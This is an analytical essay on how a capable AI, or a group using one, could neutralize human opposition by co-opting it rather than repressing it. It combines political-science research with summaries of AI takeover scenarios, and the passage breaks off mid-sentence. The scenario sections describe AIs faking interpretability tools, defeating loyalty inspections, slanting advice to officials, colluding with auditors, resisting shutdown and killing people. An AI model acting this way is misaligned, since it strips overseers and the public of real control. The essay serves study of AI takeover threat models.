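# How a capable AI could neutralize human opposition by managing it rather than suppressing it

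## What does it mean to manage opposition instead of suppressing it?

Managed opposition is political opposition that a ruler allows to exist but prevents from changing what the ruler cares about. The ruler may be a person, a party or a military council. Its opponents may run legal parties, sit in parliament, publish newspapers and even receive state funding. They may win arguments over bus fares or school curricula, but they cannot take over the government or change anything else the ruler keeps under its own control (the reserved matters).

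Many authoritarian governments manage opposition this way, and political scientists have written a good deal about how they do it. A capable AI system might one day hold power over people, for goals of its own or on behalf of a small group. Like any ruler, it would have to decide what to do about the people who object. It could use force or manage them. Outsiders might find management harder to notice, since the parties, elections and inspections that people look to for reassurance would still be there.

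### Repression, co-optation and persuasion

Repression makes it harder or riskier to oppose a ruler, through force, prison, bans or threats. Co-optation gives opponents posts, money or minor policy gains in return for restraint. Persuasion changes what people believe or want, so that fewer of them oppose the ruler to begin with.

Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, explains why autocracies last by three factors similar to these. He traces how scholars arrived at them. From the 1930s to the 1960s, writers on totalitarianism emphasized ideology and terror. Their successors noticed that autocrats also had to deliver economic results and hand out informal rewards. Older work had dismissed parties, legislatures and elections under autocracy as being for show. Only since the late 1990s have many researchers studied these institutions closely and argued that they help rulers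 stay in power.

Gerschewski borrows a definition of repression as the actual or threatened use of physical sanctions to penalize a target and deter others. He distinguishes high-intensity repression, such as breaking up a mass demonstration or jailing a well-known opposition leader, from low-intensity repression, which includes surveillance, petty harassment, limits on assembly and the denial of jobs or education. Denying people jobs or education doesn't fit easily within a definition built on physical force, but the wider list is more useful here because it shows that repression and management can overlap. A government that lets a party operate but ensures its members never get public-sector jobs is doing both.

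He uses "co-optation" more narrowly than the sense above, to mean tying "strategically-relevant actors", mainly generals and business owners, to the ruling elite through seats and party posts or through patronage and corruption. In one of his examples, Burma's military rulers gave officers separate domains to profit from, enough to keep them loyal without letting any of them grow too strong. The rulers also kept files of incriminating evidence on them. An opposition politician who accepts a ministry and goes quiet has also been co-opted in this sense.

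In his scheme, legitimation is the closest thing to persuasion. It is the process of gaining support, which can range from active consent to mere toleration. "Diffuse" support rests on ideology, religion, nationalism or a leader's charisma, while "specific" support depends on the government delivering growth, order or services. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party drew on specific support. It was popular in good economic times, and voters kept it in power for decades, until a younger generation with no memory of those times helped remove it in 2000. When a ruler governs well, the opposition may be weak because voters are satisfied rather than because the ruler has managed it, and an observer who sees only the weakness cannot tell which is the cause.

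The methods work together. Buying off likely leaders leaves a movement with nobody to head it, and repression makes resistance riskier for whoever is left. A popular government can win over the remaining leaders more easily. Gerschewski considers the link between repression and legitimation the weakest, because harsh repression can reduce a government's support and so create a need for more repression. He offers these as hypotheses and says his illustrative cases are not systematic evidence. Co-optation and legitimation, the methods that matter most for managing opposition, are also harder to measure than repression. Several datasets score repression by country, but he knew of no ready-made indicator for co-optation, and opinion surveys in autocracies are unreliable because people hide what they think.

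In practice, managing opposition mostly means co-opting it, with some persuasion and low-intensity repression, and prison in reserve for those who overstep. Lust-Okar (2005) points out in *The Manipulation of Political Opposition* that opposition groups compete with one another as well as with the state, which gives a ruler the chance to divide them. Aristotle had already listed keeping subjects busy fighting each other among the ways a tyrant stays in power.

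### Closed autocracy, electoral autocracy and democracy

Political scientists commonly classify governments by what their elections can decide. In a closed autocracy, parties don't compete in elections for national power. China is an example, though it allows eight small parties to exist on the condition that they accept the Communist Party's leadership.

An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections on terms so unequal that the ruler rarely loses. Malaysia was one for most of its history. Opposition parties were legal, won seats in parliament and sometimes governed individual states. But one coalition and its forerunner, helped by friendly newspapers and favourable district boundaries, won every national election from independence in 1957 until 2018.

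In a democracy, the government can lose an election, and it leaves office when it does. In the United Kingdom, for example, the leader of the opposition became prime minister the day after the July 2024 election.

Elections alone do not make an autocracy safe for its ruler. Seeberg (2015), in *The Power to Control*, classified autocracies from 1946 to 2008 by the kind of elections they held and compared Malaysia and the Philippines in the late 1980s. Malaysia's regime held managed elections and was stable, while the Philippine regime collapsed after an election. She explains the difference by the strength of the state and the ruler's control of the economy, which suggests that managing opposition takes resources and skill, and that holding a vote without them is risky for the ruler.

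### Sharing power and sharing the appearance of it

The idea of co-optation entered social science through *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of a democratic agency by the American sociologist Philip Selznick. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body founded in 1933, built dams, generated electricity and tried to improve farming in a poor part of the South. Its leaders said they governed with local people and through local institutions, and Selznick examined who actually made which decisions.

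Selznick defined co-optation as taking new people into an organization's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to the organization. In *formal* co-optation, the organization brings people in publicly, through committee seats, contracts or official associations. They share responsibility for decisions, and often the paperwork, but the existing leaders still make them. Selznick counted the farmers' associations that helped run the Tennessee Valley Authority's fertilizer programme as an example. In *informal* co-optation, the organization quietly gives a real say to groups strong enough to hurt it. The region's agricultural colleges and the Farm Bureau, a powerful farmers' lobby, got that kind of say. They shaped the Authority's farm programme, pushed it to give up much of its plan for public ownership of land around the reservoirs, and drew it into conflict with other federal farm agencies.

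The Authority's local committees had little power, and most of the participation that did carry power was out of sight. Anyone who judged the Authority by its lists of committees would have misread who had influence over it. Co-optation can also change the organization that does the co-opting. The Authority made policy concessions to keep the peace with the farm lobby.

William Gamson, another American sociologist, turned the distinction into two questions that researchers could apply to many cases. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 groups that had challenged authorities in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's antagonists came to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages, meaning some of what the group had asked for. Combining the two answers gives four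 possible outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Group accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Group not accepted** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

Co-optation here means acceptance without gains, as when a union leader gets a seat on a commission but wages stay the same. In pre-emption, the authorities grant part of the demand but still refuse to deal with the group that made it, which can leave the group without a cause. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson describe how co-optation can leave a group weaker than it was as an outsider. Groups that work with an elite and get nothing new for it no longer seem credible and independent, so they lose their legitimacy and then their relevance.

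Gamson's table is of limited use here because it counts gains from the challengers' side. A ruler can often raise pensions, dismiss an unpopular governor or build the road that protesters asked for without giving up anything it values. Gamson would record new advantages in each case, though the ruler would be as secure as before. The definition of co-optation used here therefore allows for minor policy gains, and a test for managed opposition has to consider what the ruler gives up by granting them.

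### Does every democracy do the same?

Democracies also channel dissent, so the presence of legal, funded and visible opposition doesn't by itself show that a system is managed. Democracies require permits for marches, refer grievances to committees and hold consultations whose results ministers ignore. Britain has paid the leader of the opposition a public salary since 1937.

The objection is right that these channels exist nearly everywhere and that their existence proves nothing either way. They differ in what the opposition can achieve through them. In Britain, the salaried Leader of the Opposition can become prime minister, as happened in 2024. Goldstone (2004) argues that the spread of democratic institutions encourages protest movements instead of reducing them. He also treats democracy as a matter of degree, since a good part of the population in most democratic societies lacks full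 access to democratic rights, and protest is often about that lack of access.

A working test is whether opponents can still change an outcome the ruler cares about. Opponents who can are an opposition in the full sense, even if they have to work through many committees to do it. But a ruler can let opponents speak and organize freely and still have complete control if they can't change any of those outcomes.

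The word "can" matters because opponents in a democracy lose most of the time. A party may spend decades out of office because voters prefer somebody else, and it still passes the test if a change in voters' minds would put it in power. Malaysia is a harder case. Its governing coalition lost in 2018, so the opposition's chance had never been zero, but an observer ten years earlier could only have said that it was small. The result of the test is therefore a matter of degree, and it may differ from one issue to the next. For example, opponents might be able to change the budget but have no influence over the army. Constitutions also put some questions beyond the reach of an ordinary majority, but that is not management in the sense used here if the same rules bind the government and there is a workable way to amend them.

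More seriously, the test depends on knowing what the ruler cares about. This is usually easy to guess with human rulers, since most want to stay in office, keep their wealth and stay out of prison. But a ruler with unfamiliar goals could repeatedly lose in public on questions that didn't matter to it, and its opponents would conclude from their victories that the system worked.

### Who does the managing

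AI could come into this in three ways, which outsiders might find hard to tell apart.

*An AI manages people for its own ends.* The usual worry is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. In this case the AI is the ruler, and its goals may be hard to identify. Staying in operation is plausibly one of them, because an AI that has been switched off can't pursue any goals.

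*An AI manages people for a small group.* A president, a company's owners or a group of officers might use an AI to watch, persuade and buy off everyone else. Their goals would be familiar human ones, but the AI would do work that once took thousands of officials, any of whom might have refused or told outsiders.

Institutions can drift into managing opposition without anyone intending it, and something like this already happens in democracies. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) studies the American community mediation movement, which arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts that its founders found slow, costly and unresponsive to local needs. The founders wanted volunteers and neighbourhoods to control how disputes were settled. Over the next quarter century the movement became more institutionalized, and the court system co-opted it to varying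 degrees. A mediation centre that comes to rely on courts for its cases has reason to work the way courts prefer, even if no judge set out to control it. Since drift involves no ruler whose preferences we could look for, the test becomes whether opponents can still change the outcomes that the arrangement keeps in place.

The remedy depends on the source of the problem. Retraining or shutting down a misaligned AI won't stop a clique that can obtain another one, and removing the clique won't fix an institution where everyone meant well.

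### An invented example

In this invented case, a country has handed its electricity grid and welfare payments to a single AI system. The system decides which power stations run and which districts lose power in a shortage. It also checks benefit claims and sends out the money. Voters elect a nine-member board every four years to oversee it. A simple majority of the board can order the system switched off, and the law requires technicians to comply. Most of what the board knows about the system comes from reports that the system writes.

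The system has critics. A political party runs candidates for the board who promise to bring back human operators. An association of benefit claimants marches whenever payments stop without explanation, and a few retired grid engineers say in public that the outage figures look too good. All of this is legal, and nobody fears arrest. The critics also win some changes. After one winter of complaints, the system changed the order in which suburbs lose power, and claimants now have sixty days to appeal instead of thirty.

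That description leaves open who is in charge. The system may now act to keep itself running, or a minister and some friends may control its instructions. Or perhaps nobody is trying to take control, and the board has got used to signing what it receives. In each case, the appeal deadline is a poor test, because a ruler could concede it without losing power. A better test is whether the board could still switch the system off. Five members would have to want it off and have good enough information to justify the vote. The technicians would then have to obey, and enough people would have to remember how to run a grid and pay pensions by hand for the shutdown to last through the first cold week.

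## Which scenarios of AI taking power leave human opposition in place?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that most scenarios of AI taking power describe a fairly sudden loss of human control. A ruler who wins that quickly has little need to manage anyone. The paper and three fictional scenarios describe slower routes, in which people keep voting, complaining and sitting on committees after these activities have stopped making a difference. In two of the stories, both from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, someone neutralizes the opponents on purpose. In the third, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, opposition is neutralized without anyone intending it.

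### Opponents managed on purpose

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in a race with a Chinese rival. By autumn 2027 the company depends on a system called Agent-4 for its research, and its safety staff suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. The story then splits into two endings, and in the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

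At this point the opponents can still change an outcome that matters to the AI. The vote would have gone the other way if two members had switched sides. It does go the other way in the "slowdown" ending, where researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and shut the system down.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 learns from the company's internal messages what evidence would make the committee stop it, and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for inspecting the inner workings of AI models. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee, delighted with the results, grants Agent-5 more autonomy. Senior officials come to rely on it as an adviser, and it slants its advice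 and trades political favours.

In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI system called Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup by the end of 2027. It holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug", and because it cares far more about certainty than speed. It loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, but a failed coup could stop it for good.

Agent-5's critics remain free to speak. A few warn that it is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial and earlier predictions of disaster have not come true. People make jokes about safety researchers, and some sceptics soften after long conversations with Agent-5. People who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. Agent-5 intends the overall result, but much of it comes from other people mocking the critics and competing with them. The safety team had also lost its most important vote before Agent-5 existed.

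According to the scenario, people probably had their last plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027. Two years later they still hold office, draw a generous basic income and post angry complaints online. By then the American and Chinese AIs have agreed to merge into a single successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly all people with biological weapons, because it no longer needs them and they are in the way of its factories.

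In a second scenario from the same group, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI serves a human. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he has an unmonitored AI retrain the company's systems to be secretly loyal to him. He gets the access he needs by telling a few submissive employees that he is investigating insider threats. After the retraining, the President creates an Oversight Committee that takes away the chief executive's special access and makes company decisions by vote, so he formally loses power.

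The committee's members think they partly control the AI. When some of them consider grabbing more power, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The heads of rival companies, whose computing power the government has transferred to OpenBrain, also think they share control. But they distrust the chief executive and demand that their own AIs inspect OpenBrain's for hidden loyalties. The government agrees, but OpenBrain's AI recognizes and defeats the tests, so the results come back clean. The rivals really are envious in the story, and they now look like envious conspiracy theorists, with less credibility than before the inspection.

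A politician close to the CEO wins the 2028 presidential election, and the CEO makes the real decisions as an adviser. The CEO could probably seize power openly using hidden flaws in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, but he has no reason to. Congress and the President might keep their titles far into the future. He believes he is carrying out his own plan, but according to the scenario's commentary, a loyal AI looks the same from the outside as one that is using him and will later turn on him.

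### Opponents nobody set out to manage

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) begins with AI systems running factories, investments and defence. People can no longer judge the systems' decisions, so they judge the results. At first some systems cheat. One that gives financial advice puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and one that runs a factory colludes with the auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist.

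People respond sensibly by penalizing a system whenever they later discover a fraud, and by adding cameras, satellite checks and audits of the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that would eventually lead to a report of trouble. This works as long as real trouble would produce a report, but machines gradually take over building the sensors, keeping the records and running the investigations.

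The opponents in this story are watchdogs, both human and automated. At first they can explain why people should fear some development, and their warnings lead to real changes. Later, nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. Some AI auditors report that all is well, while others, trained to be more suspicious, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Taking a factory apart doesn't show who is right, because it is full of machines whose purpose nobody can work out. The public grows numb to warnings, though nobody has bribed or silenced the people giving them.

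The AIs do aim to keep the reports looking good, and in the end they use force to do it. They disable sensors, seize data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. But the watchdogs had lost their influence well before that, as a side effect of how people trained the systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a similar fear, that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

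*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which no AI has to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence economies and governments both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and simply because economies and states can't run without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work instead, a strike would no longer hurt an employer. People could still vote, but a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent them.

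Oversight would weaken too. AI work might be too fast and complex for people to follow, and companies that supervised it closely would lose business to those that didn't. The board in the earlier example could keep its legal power to switch off the grid system for decades, while doing so became more disruptive every year.

Companies in this account want to replace workers, and they use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion so that they can. But nobody intends the combined result. The same process happened on a small scale when American mediation centres drifted towards working like courts. People might stay comfortable for a long time as their influence shrank, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems used more profitably.

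### How the four compare

| Scenario | Who manages the opponents | By what means | When toleration ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A misaligned AI | Arranged evidence, slanted advice, favours, prosperity | Mid-2030, when people are in the way |
| *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* | A company head, through a loyal AI | Committee seats without power, defeated inspections, favourable publicity | Possibly never |
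| Christiano | Nobody, until the final seizure | Warnings that people can't verify | When AIs seize the sensors and people try to intervene |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nobody | Economic competition, which makes people less necessary | No fixed point |

A story can show that an outcome is coherent but not that it is likely. Christiano expected misalignment to be easier to prevent, and society to be less competent, than in his story. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself doesn't take over first.

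Both AI Futures scenarios rely on an AI that is much better at politics than any person. Researchers can measure how persuasive real systems are, but the scenarios also depend on many assumptions about human institutions. The race ending passes through 2028 without describing that year's presidential election. In the story, a year earlier, many legislators, especially in the opposition party, had said that stopping AI was their top priority, and a fifth of Americans had named AI as the country's most important problem. The opposition party would have strong reason to campaign on the issue.

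The scenario implies that prosperity keeps human opposition in check. Tax revenue soars, the government is generous to people who lose their jobs, and politics becomes friendlier. That could work for a while. Good economic times helped keep Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in office for decades, and the AI needs prosperity to have this effect for less than three years.

*AI 2027* gave one company a clear lead. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, since several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Close rivals could make quiet control harder, because each would have the skill and the motive to expose the others. The chief-executive scenario assumes a single leading company for this reason. But rivals may also collude, as in *AI 2027*, where the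 Chinese AI works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it against humans.

The same scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. It acknowledges that these assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can check, it is hard to see how the chief executive could be confident of his AI's loyalty. It defends the combination as a fairly common view at leading AI companies, though many safety researchers doubt the first assumption. It also suggests that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent secret loyalties by monitoring everyone at the companies, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

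Christiano doubted that society would be as competent and unified as he had portrayed it in his own story. He thought it might break down much earlier, with AIs stealing from people and everyone shouting at each other. Opponents would then have plenty of evidence, but they might still fail because the institutions that could act on it would also break down.

An obvious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would notice what was happening and vote to stop it. The paper replies that each source of human influence weakens the others as it declines. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for example, but the companies that gained from replacing workers would have more money to spend on politics. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that voters with honest elections would fail. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that institutions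 have served people only because they needed people.

### What if people hand over power willingly?

In each of these scenarios people keep some formal say. In the autumn of 2026 AI executives and commentators argued over whether people should openly give up that say. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society, and he urged his listeners to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry shared the intuition that this was inevitable, not that they agreed it was good.

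In November, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described "handoverism" in *Handing over humanity* as the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. Her main example was the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asked how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned. She also found it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

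*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes the argument that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing decisions to AI to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Mills reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, thought people would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should.

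Executives at other companies had already spoken against the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improved itself without restraint, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November he and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

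Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought more autonomy for AI was often desirable. He also accepted that people might need to limit how far AI builds its own successors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his complaint that rivals "repeat slogans" about human control without making different products.

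Commentators disagreed about whether Amodei's denial fit his earlier statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. In February he had said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. He complained that no company had a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and said the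 only alternative he knew of that wasn't at least as bad was not to build it.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful but hard to apply. Running an electricity grid sounds like a task, but deciding which districts lose power in a shortage is closer to governing, and the system in the earlier example did both. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world in which people automate one task after another and lose their influence without voting to let AI govern.

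A willing handover differs from managed opposition because it is public. People who object know that they have lost the argument and who now decides, and the new ruler doesn't need a committee that only appears to govern. A ruler who manages opposition benefits when people believe they can still change things.

People can agree to hand over power because someone has managed what they know. In *AI 2027*, the company and the generals act willingly when they give Agent-5 more autonomy and take humans out of military decisions, respectively, but they rely on evidence and advice that Agent-5 has shaped.

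An AI that wins power in an honest vote can still neutralize the people who voted against it. Suppose two-thirds of a country votes to let an AI govern. If the AI lets the opposing third march, publish and stand for office but won't let any future majority reverse the decision, it is managing them and everyone born after the vote, however kindly it treats them. The opponents can still end the AI's rule by winning a later vote if a majority is able to reverse the decision and enough people still know how to run the country without the AI.

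## Why would a ruler who can repress tolerate opponents, and would an AI?

The ruling AI in *AI 2027* tolerates its critics for less than three years before it kills nearly everyone, but in the chief-executive scenario, Congress might keep its title indefinitely. How long a ruler tolerates opponents depends on what it gains by leaving them alone. Political scientists have suggested several such gains for human dictators, most of which involve needing something from the people they rule, such as their work, their honest opinions or their restraint. An AI might need these things at first but not later.

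### What force costs

Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, point out that force is expensive and doesn't always work. They cite Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist and later president of Brazil, who observed that Latin American military governments could concentrate on groups they called subversive but were less efficient at controlling universities, or even their own bureaucracies. Most rulers also want people to do more than stay quiet. They need bankers to lend, farmers to grow food and scientists to do research, and people do these things better when they have something to gain.

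A ruler also needs people to carry out the repression. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews models in which an army that puts down protests for a ruler becomes strong enough to demand concessions from him or overthrow him. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

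Repression makes protests rarer, but it can make the remaining ones more dangerous to the ruler. Onlookers can infer that people who risk prison to march hate the government, and may decide to join them. They would learn little about how angry people are if marching were safe.

Violent rulers also tend to fare badly after they leave office. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) examined leaders of non-democracies who had served at least five years and left office between 1946 and 2013. Within a year of leaving, 36% of those with no recorded political killings were in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 86% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. Guriev and Treisman don't claim that the violence caused these fates. A ruler with dangerous enemies might both kill more people and be more likely to end badly.

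### What frightened people hide

In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. Tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in 1968, but this crowd jeered. Film of the event shows his shock, and he was dead four days later.

*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 2012; book first published 1998) argues that dictators have enormous power over people but cannot use threats or money to find out whether people really support them. The more people fear a ruler, the less they will criticize him. So a more powerful ruler may know less about his subjects and have more reason to fear them.

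*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this idea mathematically and finds that it holds only in part. In the model, the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both can see whether people support him in public. People always do so if he is popular, and the more repressive the regime, the more likely they are to do so even if he is unpopular. The ruler then decides whether to send out his security forces, which costs less in a more repressive regime because the forces are already on the payroll. The opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not sent out his forces.

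Let *p* be the chance that the ruler is popular, judged before anyone cheers, and *q* the chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler. When people cheer, the chance that he really is popular is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

The table shows three cases with invented numbers. In all three, *p* is 40%, keeping power is worth 100 to the ruler, and the opposition challenges an undefended ruler if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is more than 30%.

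| Level of repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of sending out the forces | What happens when people cheer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 87% | 95 | The opposition believes the cheers, and the ruler is safe without his forces |
| Moderate | 80% | 45% | 70 | The ruler keeps his forces at home, the opposition challenges him, and he falls if he is unpopular |
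| Heavy | 95% | 41% | 10 | The ruler sends out his forces, whether or not he faces a real threat |

The moderately repressive ruler is in Ceaușescu's position. He has frightened people so much that their cheers are no evidence of support, but using his forces is still so expensive that he prefers to gamble. The heavily repressive ruler knows even less, yet he keeps power because his forces are cheap enough that he can act as if everyone were against him. Wintrobe's dilemma therefore gives some rulers a reason to tolerate critics, but a ruler with cheap enough forces can keep power without knowing who supports him. Under light repression, an unpopular ruler usually learns that he is unpopular, but he then has to pay 95 to defend himself.

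### Promises that allies can believe

A ruler can give a rival a ministry this year and arrest him the next. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, shows why this makes rivals hard to buy off. In her model, a rival first chooses whether to build a conspiracy or work within the regime, and a rival who thinks ahead has a reason to conspire. If he works within the regime, he becomes harmless and the ruler does better by giving him nothing. If he builds a strong enough conspiracy, he can take whatever the ruler offers and rebel anyway.

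Magaloni's solution is for the ruler to hand control over appointments to a party that people expect to last. An ambitious official will then stay loyal because he expects better posts later. Plutarco Elías Calles, who founded what became Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, ruled out his own re-election and so persuaded other powerful revolutionary leaders to share power. The party went on to replace the president every six years, so potential rivals could wait their turn instead of plotting to kill him.

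The political scientists Carles Boix and Milan Svolik explain in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013) how councils and party committees help rulers share power with their allies. Allies who meet the ruler regularly find out sooner when he is taking more than his agreed share, so small misunderstandings are less likely to end in a coup. But the arrangement works only while the allies can still remove him, because otherwise they could not act on what they found out.

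These are bargains with allies, and Magaloni doubts that a seat in parliament protects an opponent in the same way. A dictator can usually ignore opposition legislators unless they have enough votes to block a law or can threaten a riot. Legal opposition parties may still help protect the ruler's allies. If several parties can stand for election, an unhappy minister can leave the ruling party and run against the ruler, which is less risky than attempting a coup, so the ruler has to treat his ministers better. Some dictators may therefore tolerate opposition parties partly because their own supporters want the option of leaving the ruling party.

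### Competence instead of fear

In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) argue that many recent autocrats stay in power by convincing people that they govern well. Most people judge a ruler by their own living standards and by what they see in the media. A smaller, better-informed group can tell when he is incompetent, so he buys its members off or censors them. In their model, the ruler divides his spending between propaganda, censorship, police and payments to this elite. Visible violence works against him, because a competent leader shouldn't need it.

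To see whether violence had fallen, they collected data on autocrats who first took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. The share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62% of those who started in the 1980s to 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of the 1970s group to 16% of the 2000s group. The share facing allegations of torture fell less, from 96% of the 1980s group to 74% of the 2000s group. Human rights groups watch more closely than they used to, which should have pushed the later figures up. A decline in civil wars doesn't explain the fall in killings, which is steeper among rulers who fought none.

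After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Singapore's long-serving leader Lee Kuan Yew told China's premier, Li Peng, about the newer approach. When communist students occupied schools in Singapore, Lee had cordoned off the buildings, cut the water and electricity, and waited. He told the parents that dysentery was going to spread, and the sit-in ended. An AI that ran a country's power grid could also cut the electricity to an occupied building and wait.

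The data show that autocrats kill less than they used to, but the reasons are harder to establish. Guriev and Treisman emphasize the spread of higher education and accept that international pressure and new technology probably contributed. Rulers can also return to force. Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people after the coup attempt of 2016, and Syria's Bashar al-Assad averaged nearly 1,500 political killings a year from 2000, when he took power, to 2015.

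### Do tolerant rulers last longer?

Gandhi and Przeworski used data on 139 countries between 1946 and 1996 to test whether parties and legislatures help autocrats survive. They predicted whether each ruler needed no parties, a single party, or several parties in a legislature, given the strength of his opposition. They judged that strength by how many parties he had inherited, how often the regime had already changed leaders, and what share of other countries were democracies. Rulers who had at least the predicted level of these institutions lasted 8.38 years on average, and those who had less lasted 3.30.

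A gap of five years is large, but the institutions may be a result of the ruler's security rather than its cause. A ruler with the army and the main businesses behind him can safely allow a parliament, and he might have lasted just as long without one. Pepinsky (2013) makes a version of this objection in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, drawing on theories that treat such institutions as by-products of deeper political and economic relations.

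Gandhi and Przeworski partly address this problem by comparing each ruler with what his circumstances called for, but they admit they are far from certain that their indicators capture those circumstances. Their scoring also leaves room for reverse causation. A country with several parties but no legislature gets the lowest score, and most such cases come from periods of transition, often when a new autocrat has not yet banned the old parties. Some rulers may therefore have scored low because they fell before they could set up institutions.

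The figures are also weaker evidence for tolerating opponents than the headline result suggests. Among rulers whose circumstances called for a single party, those with no parties lasted 3.61 years, those with one lasted 9.13, and those who allowed several lasted 8.79. Having a party to bring people in was associated with a much longer stay in power, but letting opponents have their own parties made little further difference. Magaloni likewise found that single-party regimes outlasted those that let other parties compete.

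Other research suggests the opposite, that rulers do better with fewer constraints. According to *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer*, a study of constitutional reforms, leaders who remove term limits cut their risk of losing office by more than 40%. But a weak ruler would struggle to abolish term limits, so the result may again reflect how secure these leaders already were. Neither study can show how many years a particular dictator would gain by legalizing his opponents.

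### A model with invented numbers

The reasons so far can be put into a simple comparison. Toleration costs the ruler whatever it concedes to its opponents, and they may bring it down anyway. Repression costs police, prisons and lost work, and it may also fail. A ruler who weighs these costs tolerates opponents when

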